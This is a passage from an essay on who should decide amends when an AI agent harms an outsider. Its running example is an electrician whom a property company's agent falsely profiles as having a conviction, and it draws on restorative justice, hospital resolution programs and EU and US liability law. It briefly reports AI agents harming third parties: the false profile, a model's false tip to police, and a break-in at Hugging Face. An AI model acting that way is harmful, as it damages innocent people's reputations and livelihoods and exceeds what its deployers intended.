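None of the writers above argues that the harmed person alone should decide. Christie and Zehr want a joint decision, and so does anyone who takes the conference as a model. Walker gives victims' needs priority but also makes communities responsible for demanding repair. The argument from standing supports giving the harmed person a veto, but only over amends that fall short of what the company owes.

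A veto is worth little unless refusing an offer has consequences for the party who made it. An offender facing prosecution has a reason to make a serious offer, because the case can go back to court if the conference fails. But if the electrician refuses the company's $500, the company keeps the money. She could sue, but unless suing is cheap enough to be a real threat, refusing leaves her with nothing. A joint decision has the same weakness, since the company can refuse too.

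### Objections and replies

An old rule of fairness is that nobody should judge their own case. Paulina is an extreme example of why the rule exists. When her husband points out that she may have the wrong man, she answers that if the doctor is innocent, he is "really screwed". The rule is a strong reason not to let a harmed person decide what happened and who answers for it. It is an equally strong reason not to let the property company decide, since the company has been judging its own case from the start. But the rule hardly applies to acceptance, because the electrician judges nobody when she says she isn't satisfied.

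Walker also replies by asking whether Paulina would have picked up a gun if she had had another way to claim what she needed. Some survivors of detention and torture dislike the play because it makes the victim look crazed. Stories like this may contribute to the fear of vengeful victims, but it would be unwise to design a process on the assumption that every claimant will be reasonable.

The harmed person's demands may be excessive. Christie considered the objection that a strong victim would squeeze a poor offender, and that a strong offender would laugh at any mention of compensation. He answered that many crimes take place between equals, and that the two sides would talk in public, where the damage might look smaller than it did in papers written to impress an insurance company. He also described Herman Bianchi's work on medieval sanctuaries, where a killer who had promised 1,000 guilders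 and couldn't pay could negotiate the debt down to an amount he could manage. Zehr and Mika similarly say that obligations must be achievable.

These replies were meant for poor offenders and don't fit a large AI developer well. The electrician and the company aren't equals. The company could afford almost any payment she might name, so its ability to pay wouldn't usefully limit the amount. Christie also wanted conciliators to have no power, which might suit two neighbors but would leave the electrician facing an offender who can laugh at her.

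A law could let the harmed person choose any mix of apology, correction and payment, provided that the payment stayed below a limit fixed in advance, say, twice the loss she could document. Companies would know the most they could owe, and she would keep control over the things she understands best. The limit would disadvantage people whose losses are large but hard to prove, as damage to a reputation often is. The law would therefore need an exception for unusual cases, and someone would have to decide which cases qualify.

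If either side complained, a court could review the agreed amends. Zehr and Gohar report that many people in the field want some form of the legal system as a backup and a guardian of basic rights, as the youth courts are in New Zealand. The court could check whether the amends fell within a range that a reasonable person might accept, and it should look for agreements that give too little as well as too much. But it would have to leave alone agreements that it merely would have written differently. If it replaced every figure it disliked, the court would be making the decision, and the harmed person could again only make submissions.

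Similar victims may also end up with very different amends. One electrician asks for an apology and $300, and another, with the same false profile and the same losses, asks for $8,000 and gets it. Zehr and Mika don't think fairness requires uniform outcomes. They would secure it by giving everyone support and opportunity and by preventing discrimination by ethnicity, class or sex. This is convincing when the two women want different things, but much less so when one got more because she had a lawyer or more nerve. Support would then have to include telling the other what people in her position usually receive.

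Finally, some harmed people can't take part because they are children, too ill, or dead, and a job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejected may never find out. Others may not want to meet the company that accused them of fraud. Zehr and Gohar say that restorative approaches still matter when a party is unwilling or unable to meet. A relative or an advocate could speak for some of these people. Wong and Rieder propose that the community should take on the repair when responsibility is obscured or insufficient. Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise wants everyone involved in designing and using an AI system to share responsibility for its risks.

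It isn't obvious who the community would be for one electrician, or who would pay on its behalf. But even if she is absent, the company can correct the profile and, provided she doesn't object, write to her clients. If she doesn't answer, someone else will have to decide the amount of compensation, and the company shouldn't record her silence as acceptance.

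## The case for letting the developer or deployer decide

The property company could correct the false profile this afternoon, even if the electrician never answers its emails, while a court might take months to order the correction. Speed is one of the company's several advantages, and the best evidence about these advantages comes from hospitals that decide for themselves what to offer patients they injure.

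### What a company can do that an outsider can't

The agent's logs would show which two people it confused and when it published the result. The company's staff can read and understand the logs in an hour. A tribunal would first have to order the company to hand them over, and then find someone to interpret them.

The developer and deployer, which may be separate companies, can also change the system. The property company can make its agent check identities before it publishes. Only the developer can change the underlying model, which may also be inventing convictions for people profiled by other deployers. A judge could order either company to fix the fault but would depend on its engineers to learn which fixes are possible. But if the decision is left to the companies and each blames the other, nobody decides whether amends have been made.

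The company can also pay quickly. In an American defamation suit, the electrician would normally have to prove that the company was at least careless. The company can pay her without waiting for that proof.

Suppose the agent has mistaken 3,000 tradespeople for other people. Few could afford a lawyer to recover a few hundred dollars. The company could publish a scale for all of them, with a fixed sum for a falsely reported conviction and more for documented loss of work. Two electricians with the same losses would then get the same money, even if one bargained harder, though the company could also set the whole scale too low.

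Another argument is moral and rests on Walker's condition that the wrongdoer accept responsibility. If a tribunal establishes the facts, sets the sum and dictates the letter, the company only has to comply. Schulz (2025), in *Resolution After Medical Injuries*, describes a patient called Aviva whose case went roughly this way. When she was 14, a hospital gave her ten times the ordered dose of adrenaline and nearly killed her. Her mother sued, and the case reached court more than two years later. Aviva received compensation but no apology, and she never learned whether the hospital had changed anything. After Schulz's research team put her in touch with the hospital, it apologized to her directly and began using her case to teach staff.

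Aviva's story is a good reason to want the hospital to come forward on its own, but a weaker reason to let it judge when it has done enough, because Aviva knew what was missing and the hospital apparently didn't.

### The UN standard for company complaint procedures

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are the main international standard for complaint procedures that companies run themselves, though they aren't legally binding on companies. Under Principle 29, a business should set up or join an effective "operational-level grievance mechanism" for people and communities it may harm, so that it can deal with their complaints early and repair the harm directly. The electrician would qualify even though she was never a customer, and she wouldn't need a legal claim or have to try a court first.

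Principle 31 lists eight criteria for judging whether such a mechanism is effective. The right-hand column illustrates what each might mean for the electrician.

| Criterion | What the company should do | For the electrician |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Earn the trust of the people the mechanism is for, and answer for its fairness | The team that ran the agent doesn't handle her complaint |
| Accessible | Make the mechanism known, and help people who face barriers | A complaint link on the profile works without an account |
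| Predictable | Publish the steps, a rough timetable and the possible outcomes | She knows on the first day when to expect an answer |
| Equitable | Give people reasonable access to information, advice and expertise | She sees the relevant logs and gets advice on the $500 |
| Transparent | Keep people informed, and publish how the mechanism performs | She can look up how many others complained and what they received |
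| Rights-compatible | Make sure that remedies respect international human rights | The remedy deals with the damage to her reputation |
| A source of continuous learning | Use complaints to prevent further harm | The agent starts checking identities |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Consult users on the design, and resolve complaints by discussion | The company talks to her before it names a figure |

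Under the United Nations commentary on the last criterion, a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide its outcome alone. The company should seek an agreed solution, and if someone has to rule, it should be an independent third party. The commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 29* adds that companies shouldn't use their complaint mechanisms to keep people out of court. Shift's *Pillar 3* describes a wider system in which courts and other state bodies are the foundation and companies provide a remedy at an early stage.

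The UN human rights office applies the principles to technology companies through its B-Tech project. OHCHR B-Tech's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021) argues that a company's own proactive and empathetic response will often be the quickest and most efficient route to a remedy. A companion paper, *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021), treats remedy as dependent on a range of actors. Company procedures can also work across borders, which courts find difficult, as Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 28* notes. This is an advantage for someone harmed by a foreign developer's model.

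In practice, few mechanisms outside the state were fulfilling their intended role, according to a report to the UN Human Rights Council. Angelini observes in *Operational-level Grievance Mechanisms* that most company procedures have no government oversight, though some bring in third parties to ensure fairness.

### Hospitals that admit their errors

Some American hospitals have tried something close to this approach for about 25 years. In a communication-and-resolution program, the hospital tells the patient that something went wrong, investigates, explains what it found and apologizes. If it concludes that it was at fault, it offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, report that the US agency for Medicare and Medicaid now requires hospitals to declare whether they have such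 a program. Most hospitals still don't have one, according to Sokol-Hessner, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm*, and those that do may apply it unevenly.

The University of Michigan's program is the best known. From July 2001, its health system admitted fault and offered money whenever its own investigation found an error. If it found none, it explained why and vigorously defended against the claim. Risk managers with clinical backgrounds led the investigations, and by February 2003 the health system had fully tied the program to its patient safety work. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, compared 1,131 claims from before and after the change.

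| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Share of closed claims that received payment | 50.5% | 42.8% |
| Patient compensation, per $1,000 of revenue | $16.64 | $6.90 |
| Legal costs, per $1,000 of revenue | $2.26 | $0.88 |

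Hospitals had feared that admitting errors would lead to more lawsuits, but at Michigan it didn't. The program may not account for all of the drop in claims, because malpractice claims were also falling statewide in the later years and the study had no comparison group.

Almost nine-tenths of the fall in costs came from lower compensation to patients, and the rest from lower legal bills. That could be good news if the hospital was injuring fewer people. Patients may also have kept more of each payment, since UW Medicine, which advises hospitals on these programs, says that a greater share of settlements goes to patients when lawyers take less. Or patients may have accepted less than they would have won. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and a company using it for guidance might not care.

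Other hospitals report similar or weaker results. The American Association for Physician Leadership reports that after Erlanger, a health system in Tennessee, started a program in 2009, its annual claims fell by 66% and the time to close a case fell from 17 months to eight. Erlanger resolved 43% of its error cases by apology alone, but that figure doesn't show whether those patients wanted nothing more or didn't know they could ask for more.

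*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) reports that only 5% of the events handled by four hospitals led to claims or lawsuits. The median payment was $75,000, but 91% of events didn't meet the criteria for compensation. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compares the hospitals with similar ones that had no program. It reports better trends in new claims and legal defense costs at some of the hospitals with the program and worse trends at none. *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims* identifies three serious statistical flaws in that comparison. According to *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, Kachalia and his co-authors have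 since said that they didn't intend a causal analysis.

In the review *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, Schultz (2024) judged the evidence on reducing complaints and claims "very weak". The review covered five studies of these programs, but its summary table lists a finding on patient satisfaction for only one, and researchers have mostly measured the outcomes hospitals wanted to know about.

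### What the patients said

An interview study led by Jennifer Moore (now Schulz) is more useful on fairness. Her team interviewed 27 patients, three relatives and ten staff at three hospitals in 2016. According to AJMC's *Study Finds Patients Satisfied With Communication-and-Resolution Programs* (2017), 18 of the 30 patients and relatives had a positive experience overall, and only two called the program unfair. Of the 27 who had received compensation, 16 were satisfied with it. Those who were unhappy tended to dislike how the hospital had communicated with them overall.

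Contact from the hospital's risk managers made 19 of the 30 suspicious of the hospital's motives. Healio's *Medically injured patients desire to know more about prevention efforts* (2017) adds that 17 thought the hospital hadn't been proactive enough with its offer, and that 24 heard nothing about what it was doing to prevent the injury from happening again. Most of the people interviewed, including staff, found it helpful to have the patient's lawyer present.

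These numbers are encouraging for a process that the wrongdoer runs, but the sample was favorable to it. The programs' administrators identified the eligible patients, and the study included only people who could no longer sue because they had settled or run out of time. It included no one who had rejected the offer and gone to court.

Irene, one of Schulz's patients, was in constant pain after an operation with surgical mesh, and her doctors told her it was all in her head. Other patients led her to a lawyer, who got her into the hospital's program. At a single meeting, the surgeon, a nurse and a senior official apologized. She received $30,000 and left feeling "pretty amazing", but she asked why she had needed to go "hunting around" for a process that the hospital could have offered her. The hospital had in effect decided that nothing had gone wrong, and without the lawyer that decision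 might well have stood.

The electrician is in a weaker position than Irene. A hospital expects to see its patients again, and it knows that an injured one may sue for a great deal. Before Michigan's program began, the average lawsuit cost the health system $405,921. An electrician who has lost two jobs poses no such threat. Kachalia and colleagues left out claims under $5,000 from patients without lawyers, reasoning that such payments mainly serve to restore patient relations. The electrician's $500 claim would have been left out too, so the Michigan figures don't measure how well a company handles thousands of small claims. They also offer little support for payment without a finding of fault, since Michigan paid when it found an error.

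### What AI companies have promised

Pi and Proctor (2025) argue in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* that rules on AI concentrate on preventing harm and do too little for people already harmed. They count a company's internal complaint procedure as one of three routes to redress, alongside courts and public bodies such as ombudsmen.

AI developers' best-known promises to pay are made to customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have promised, subject to conditions, to protect business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. A photographer who sues such a customer may face a richer opponent, but the promise gives her no claim of her own. The electrician's complaint is about a falsehood, so a copyright indemnity wouldn't help even the property company.

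Some complaint routes are open to outsiders. In its 2025 privacy policy, OpenAI invited people to report false statements about them in ChatGPT's answers. It warned that it might not be able to correct every error, in which case people could ask it to remove their personal information from the answers. By signing the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to name a contact for copyright holders and handle their complaints.

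Both routes serve people who already have legal rights over their personal data or creative work, and neither guarantees compensation. The code's safety chapter covers serious incidents, but developers report those to the authorities. A third party like the Philadelphia police would still depend on the developer's goodwill to hear about the incident.

### The conflict of interest

A company that decides what it owes is deciding how much of its own money to give up. It also interprets the logs, and an honest interpretation may bring in more claimants. These interests can bias its decisions even if nobody lies. Benjamin and Gallagher, who support the hospital programs, write that people "minimize, rationalize" and hope the trouble will pass.

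Steve Kraman founded the first of these programs, at a veterans' hospital in Kentucky. By 2015, when the Wall Street Journal published the letter *Resolution Systems May Not Help*, he was saying that patients were being "greatly shortchanged". Sokol-Hessner and colleagues report a related warning from patients' advocates about hospitals that answer only to themselves. The advocates argue that, with no outside requirement to do better, these hospitals have mostly based their responses on legal risk, which has added to patients' suffering. In Britain, the Post Office's part in compensating the sub-postmasters it wrongly accused is a well-known example of the same problem.

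Suspicion can also hurt a company that means well. *Distrust may compel patients to accept lower compensation*, in Cardiovascular Business, reports that Mello and other researchers found patients may be more likely to accept a lower offer than a full one, apparently because a full offer makes them distrust the hospital's motives. An outside check would give such patients a reason to believe that a generous offer has no hidden motive.

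Defenders of the company's role can reply that its decision need only be provisional. The company would investigate, pay and apologize, and anyone dissatisfied could appeal to somebody independent. People who took the money could still sue. This would keep the speed of a company decision and remove much of the danger, provided that the company preserves the logs and gives its reasons, because people need both to appeal effectively.

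But an appeal helps only those who use it. Suppose the agent's 3,000 tradespeople are each owed $4,000, and the company offers each of them $500. If one in twenty appeals and wins the full amount, the company pays about $2 million of the $12 million it owes, saving about $10 million even though it lost every appeal. To remove this incentive to make low offers, a successful appeal would have to reopen similar cases or carry a penalty, and the appeal body would need to see the offers that nobody had challenged.

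### Making the first offer and having the last word

Most of the arguments for letting the company decide support a duty to make the first offer. The company should explain what happened because it has the logs, and pay early because it can. Taking responsibility also means acting before it is forced to. None of this requires the company to declare that it has made amends. If a man breaks his neighbor's window, offering to replace it is part of making amends, but announcing that the two of them are now even is not.

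Equal treatment is the only argument that supports giving the company more say, because a published compensation scale loses much of its value if every claimant can negotiate a different figure. But an appeal body could apply the company's scale to each case, and raise it for everyone if it was too low.

The company will also have to stop working on the case at some point, and it can fairly tell the electrician that it has done everything it believes it owes. But that is the company's opinion, and if she disagrees, the company is the wrong party to decide who is right.

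## The case for an independent decision-maker

The best-known argument for handing a dispute to an outsider counts against both the company and the electrician, so ruling out the company doesn't make the electrician the right person to settle their disagreement.

### Judges in their own cause

John Locke argued for an impartial judge in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He conceded that if people lived without a government and each enforced his own rights, they would favor themselves and their friends, and anger would lead them to punish others too harshly. A man unjust enough to injure his brother, Locke wrote, "will scarce be so just as to condemn himself for it". He thought such people lacked a settled law, an impartial judge with authority to apply it, and the power to carry out the judgment.

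The property company resembles the man who injured his brother. The electrician would be judging people who publicly called her a fraud, and she has reason to be angry. Even if both were sincere in estimating what her reputation was worth, the company's figure would nearly always be lower.

In practice the company's bias does more damage, because the company can act on it alone. It can offer the electrician far too little and close the case the same day, whereas the electrician can't collect on an excessive demand unless somebody makes the company pay.

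Locke, who made the classic case for impartial judges, thought a magistrate could pardon a crime but couldn't waive the compensation due to the injured person, which only that person could give up. On his argument, an independent judge should decide what happened, what is owed and whether the company has delivered it, but the electrician decides whether to accept the amends.

### What a private settlement leaves out

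Locke's argument is much weaker if the two sides settle freely, because neither is then judging alone. Other reasons for involving an outsider apply even when both sides are satisfied with the settlement.

Suppose the company pays the electrician $3,000 to keep quiet, and she is happy with the deal. The agent still confuses people who share a name, and next month it calls a plumber a thief. He had no part in the deal, and neither side had any reason to spend money on protecting him. A regulator could make the company fix the agent regardless of what the two had agreed.

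Secrecy also makes it hard to treat like cases alike, because one claimant can't find out what another received. Courts usually explain their decisions in public, and later claimants can rely on them. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), goes further than most laws. Under its preamble, member states should publish their appeal courts' final judgments, and the European Commission should collect them in a public database. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. That could mean later claimants need much less expert evidence, although it's unclear what counts as a series when a developer changes its software every week.

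An outsider with legal powers can also get the facts. Courts can order a company to hand over its logs. National regulators under the EU's AI Act can demand documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Under the directive, if a claimant presents a plausible case and the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This gives companies a reason to keep their logs, even in cases that never reach a hearing.

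### Five kinds of independent body

Independent bodies differ in which decisions they can make and in how much say they give the harmed person. She has a voice if the body hears her side before it decides, and a veto if the decision doesn't bind her until she accepts it.

| Body | What happened and who answers for it | What is owed | Whether the company delivered it | The harmed person's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
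| Court | Decides, and can compel evidence | Decides, mostly in money | Enforces its order, usually if she comes back | Voice, but no veto over the judgment |
| Regulator | Decides whether the company broke the rules | Fines the company or orders changes, but seldom awards her compensation | Can check compliance | Can complain, but often has neither voice nor veto |
| Ombudsman | Investigates, often on paper | Recommends or orders payment, correction or apology | Sometimes follows up | Voice, and in some schemes a veto |
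| Arbitration panel | Decides on the evidence the two sides bring | Decides, usually with little chance of appeal | Leaves enforcement to the courts | Voice, and a veto only over whether to start |
| No-fault fund | Decides whether the harm qualifies, not who was to blame | Pays according to its rules | Delivers the money itself | Limited voice, and a veto if she may refuse the money and sue |

The table leaves out the fourth decision, acceptance, because it stays with her whichever body she uses.

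An ombudsman investigates complaints outside the courts, normally at no charge to the person complaining. Some can only recommend a remedy, so they provide Locke's impartial judge without the power to enforce the judgment. A final decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, however, binds the bank or insurer if the customer accepts it, and a customer who refuses can still go to court. That is a far better veto than the electrician's right to turn down $500. But the service mainly hears complaints from firms' own customers, and the electrician was not a customer.

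Arbitrators get their authority from both sides' agreement. Companies often put arbitration clauses in their terms of service, but the electrician never accepted any terms, so the property company would have to persuade her to arbitrate after the harm. If she agreed, the hearing would probably be private, and the plumber would again learn nothing from it.

A no-fault fund pays for a certain kind of harm regardless of who was to blame. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme covers personal injury this way and in return bars most lawsuits for compensation. The American vaccine injury program lets people reject its award and sue. A fund could help someone like Shambaugh, who couldn't identify the person responsible. Canato instead argues for liability without fault for breaches of technical, ethical and safety standards, because so many people contribute to an AI system that it's often impossible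 to blame any one of them. But a no-fault fund would pay without anyone accepting responsibility, so by Walker's standard the payment wouldn't count as amends.

### What European law offers now

Since August 2, 2026, anyone in the EU with grounds to think somebody has broken the AI Act has been able to complain to a regulator, even if they are neither a user nor the person harmed. However, Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, only requires the regulator to take the complaint "into account" in its work. It doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling or money. The official reason, given in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies.

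Pi and Proctor call the AI Act's complaint and explanation rights, which were missing from the first draft, a significant step towards redress for individuals. That seems generous in the electrician's case, because a false profile isn't in itself a breach of the Act, so she might have no grounds to complain. She might also have trouble finding the right office. In April 2026 the Commission listed a national contact point for eight of the 27 member states, and three of those choices still needed final approval.

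Complaints about some of the largest systems go to the European Commission. Under amendments that the Council of the EU (2026) published, the Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can act on a complaint, inspect a company's premises, order access to its systems and make it preserve data. It can also turn a company's promises into binding commitments and reopen the case if the company breaks them. The company has a right to answer the findings and see the file, but the amendments give the complainant no equivalent right, and the fines go into the EU budget.

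The Act does give companies one reason to make amends. A regulator setting a fine has to consider, where appropriate, what the company did to reduce the harm to the people affected. The regulator therefore indirectly judges how good the amends were, although the harmed person may never hear what it concluded.

The right to an explanation is much narrower than the right to complain. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation only from a deployer that made a decision about her using certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could qualify even if she never used the software. The electrician wouldn't qualify because the property company made no decision about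 her when it published something about her.

Even the job applicant may have to wait, because although the article has formally applied since August, the rules that classify those systems as high-risk don't start until December 2, 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. AlgoSoc, an academic research program, also argues that the right is overshadowed by a similar one in EU data protection law.

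The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive provides for compensation when defective products, including software such as AI systems, cause damage. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. Any person who suffers a kind of damage the directive covers can claim, whether or not she bought or used the product. She has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, showing that a defect or causal link is likely can be enough for the court to presume it. No contract can exclude the company's liability to her.

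The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could claim, but a ruined reputation and canceled jobs don't qualify. If the agent had wiped the electrician's customer records, that loss wouldn't qualify either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. She might have a claim if the episode had caused her a medically recognized psychological illness. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so someone hurt by a hobbyist's agent might have no claim under it.

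A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. It concerned ordinary fault-based claims, where national law may recognize losses that product liability leaves out. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have lightened the burden of proof, let courts demand evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew it on October 6, 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes the reason the Commission gave that February, "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. People in the electrician's position lost most from the withdrawal, since they still have to prove fault under national rules.

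Her best route in the EU is probably data protection law, which both the AI Act and the new directive leave intact. A false record of a conviction is inaccurate personal data, so she can demand that the property company correct or erase it, complain to a data protection authority, and sue for both financial and non-financial loss. She can also sue for defamation under national law. Neither route requires her to have used the AI system.

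### What Congress might add

In the United States, the electrician can already sue under state defamation or negligence law, even without having used the agent. Several federal proposals would make such suits easier, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the incidents of July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police and the break-in at Hugging Face are both good examples of such actions. The electrician might be able to use the Act against the model's developer, but not against a property company that only deployed the model. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

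Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems. Private parties and attorneys general are among those who could sue, on grounds such as defective design and failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would apply to the property company too, because it would give deployers as well as developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a move towards treating AI like other products.

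The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill for the states. It would make developers of the most advanced AI systems liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault, and stop them from using forced arbitration or liability waivers to avoid claims. People would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. The bill wouldn't help the electrician, because her harm is serious to her but not catastrophic.

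Tran (2026) reports in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that the White House's March framework recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. "Third parties" here means people who misuse a model, not the people they harm. Under such a law, a harmed person could be left with a claim only against the misuser, who may be anonymous or unable to pay.

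These proposals would give harmed people more power to take their claims to court. How the court then handles a claim depends on the kind of loss involved.

### The electrician in court and before an ombudsman

Suppose the two canceled jobs would have earned the electrician $1,200. She has lost more from a drop in inquiries since the profile appeared, but she can't prove what caused it. She sues the property company for defamation in an American state court.

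The electrician's lawyer uses the court's powers to get the logs, which help prove carelessness because they show that the agent merged two people's records and nobody checked the result. She also has to show that the statement was false and about her, that others read it, and that it harmed her. Mark Walters, a radio host, lost a case of this kind in Georgia in 2025. ChatGPT had generated a statement for a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist hadn't believed it, and Walters couldn't show any loss. In the electrician's case, two clients believed the agent's statement about her.

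Suppose a jury awards her $1,200 for the lost jobs and $15,000 for her reputation. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, and 60 hours at $300 an hour comes to $18,000, so winning would leave her $1,800 worse off. Few lawyers would take a case this small for a share of the award. A small-claims court would be cheaper, but some states don't let those courts hear defamation cases. The judgment also wouldn't require anyone to write to her clients, and if copies of the profile were still online a year later, she would have to raise the matter herself.

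The woman harmed by the AI system has no ombudsman to go to, but a legislature could create one for AI deployers, with the powers of Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service and a duty to hear people who were never customers. She would first complain to the company that deployed the system. If she had no satisfactory answer after eight weeks, she could submit a form to the ombudsman at no charge. An investigator would then ask the company for its logs and ask her what would put things right.

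The ombudsman then decides that the company must pay her $1,200 for the jobs and $2,500 for the damage to her reputation, publish a correction at the address of the old profile, write to both clients, and ask search engines to remove surviving copies. The company must report back after three months. She can accept the decision, which then binds the company, or reject it and sue. The $3,700 total is less than the $16,200 the jury gave her, but she keeps all of it, and the letters may bring back more work than either sum would.

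The comparison overstates the ombudsman's advantages in some ways. Nobody cross-examines the company's engineers in an ombudsman's review, so misleading logs might go unnoticed. If her losses had been $200,000, or if the two companies had blamed each other, she would have been wise to go to court.

### Cost, delay and apology

Using an independent body can cost more than the harm itself. Pi and Proctor point out that seeking redress often takes time, money and expertise that marginalized people can't spare. A free ombudsman removes much of the cost to the claimant, but somebody still has to pay for the investigation. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office can recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement from companies that broke the rules. A legislature could apply the same rule to complaints, although a body that depends on fees from companies may start to favor those companies.

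Delay is harder to excuse, because a false profile does more harm the longer it stays up. The company can still correct it while the case is pending. An ombudsman could order a correction within days if the falsehood were easy to prove, for example if the electrician had an official record showing no convictions. American courts would find it harder to act this quickly, because free speech law makes judges reluctant to order anyone to remove a statement before trial.

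Judges may not understand AI systems, which is a reason to give them help. The AI Office can already appoint outside experts and auditors.

Courts mostly award money, but independent bodies needn't be limited to that. The human rights categories that Pi and Proctor list also include restoring what someone lost, rehabilitation, guarantees that the harm won't happen again, and "satisfaction", which can mean a public acknowledgment. An ombudsman or regulator with the right powers could order most of these remedies, including a change to the agent, and then check the result.

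Courts in Japan can order a publisher to print an apology in a defamation case, a practice the country's Supreme Court upheld in 1956. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled in 1991, in a case involving a newspaper, that ordering an apology violates freedom of conscience. Even where it's legal, an ordered apology shows little more than obedience, so an independent body does better to require the company to state the facts and let it decide whether to express regret. Canato would add restorative dialogue to no-fault liability, which might give the company an occasion to apologize in its own words.

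An independent body can provide vindication. The electrician's clients have little reason to believe her when she says the profile was false, and they may suspect that the company retracted it to avoid a lawsuit. An independent body has nothing to gain from ruling that she has no conviction. But a public ruling would have to name her, and some people in her position would rather not have another page online with their name beside the word "fraud".

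## Whether taking part in the decision leaves harmed people better off

An ombudsman could rule in the electrician's favor without her meeting anyone from the property company. Supporters of restorative justice expect she would be better off if she also helped work out the amends. Criminologists have tested a version of this idea on victims of crime by comparing cases that went to a restorative conference with similar cases that didn't.

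### Ten trials of restorative conferences

The best evidence is still the 2013 review that Strang and colleagues wrote for the Campbell Collaboration, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of social programs. It covers ten randomized trials, with 1,879 offenders and 734 interviewed victims. Two trials were in Canberra, one in Indianapolis and seven in the UK. The crimes included thefts by children, burglaries, street robberies and serious assaults. All the offenders had accepted responsibility.

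Each trial randomly assigned cases to a conference or a control group. In Canberra, the control group went to court, while a conference replaced prosecution for the others. In the UK, everyone went through the usual process, whether court, a police caution, probation or prison, and the conference was added to it. In Indianapolis, the control group went to other programs that kept young offenders out of court, including mediation.

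| What victims reported | Trials | Conference group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the handling of their case | Canberra | 60% | 46% |
| Satisfied with the handling of their case | Seven UK trials | 72% | 60% |
| Satisfied with the handling of their case | Indianapolis | 92% | 68% |
| Thought the process was fair | Seven UK trials | 73% | 61% |
| Received an apology | Canberra | 72% | 19% |
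| Received an apology | London burglary | 96% | 7% |
| Received an apology | London robbery | 100% | 14% |
| Judged the apology sincere | London burglary | 57% | 7% |
| Judged the apology sincere | London robbery | 79% | 11% |
| Judged it sincere or somewhat sincere | Canberra violence | 58% | 11% |
| Judged it sincere or somewhat sincere | Canberra property | 55% | 10% |
| Expected the offender to do it to them again | Canberra | 5% | 18% |
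| Would harm the offender if they had the chance | Canberra violence | 9% | 45% |
| Would harm the offender if they had the chance | London robbery | 3% | 14% |

Taking part in the decision makes victims moderately more satisfied and far more likely to get an apology. Almost 90% of the Canberra victims wanted one. No court there included an apology in its decision, so the few victims in the court group who got one had to arrange it separately.

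The sincerity figures appear to be shares of all victims, because 7% of the London burglary control group received an apology and the same 7% called it sincere. If so, conferences led to more sincere apologies mainly because they led to more apologies. Roughly four in ten of the burglary apologies in the conference group left the victim unconvinced. Nearly all of the few apologies in the control group convinced the victim, probably because an offender who apologizes without a conference to prompt him means it.

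The desire for revenge fell most among victims of violence. Few property victims wanted to hurt anyone in the first place (9% of the Canberra court group and 6% of the conference group), and the electrician is probably more like them. Conferences did not consistently change whether victims blamed themselves.

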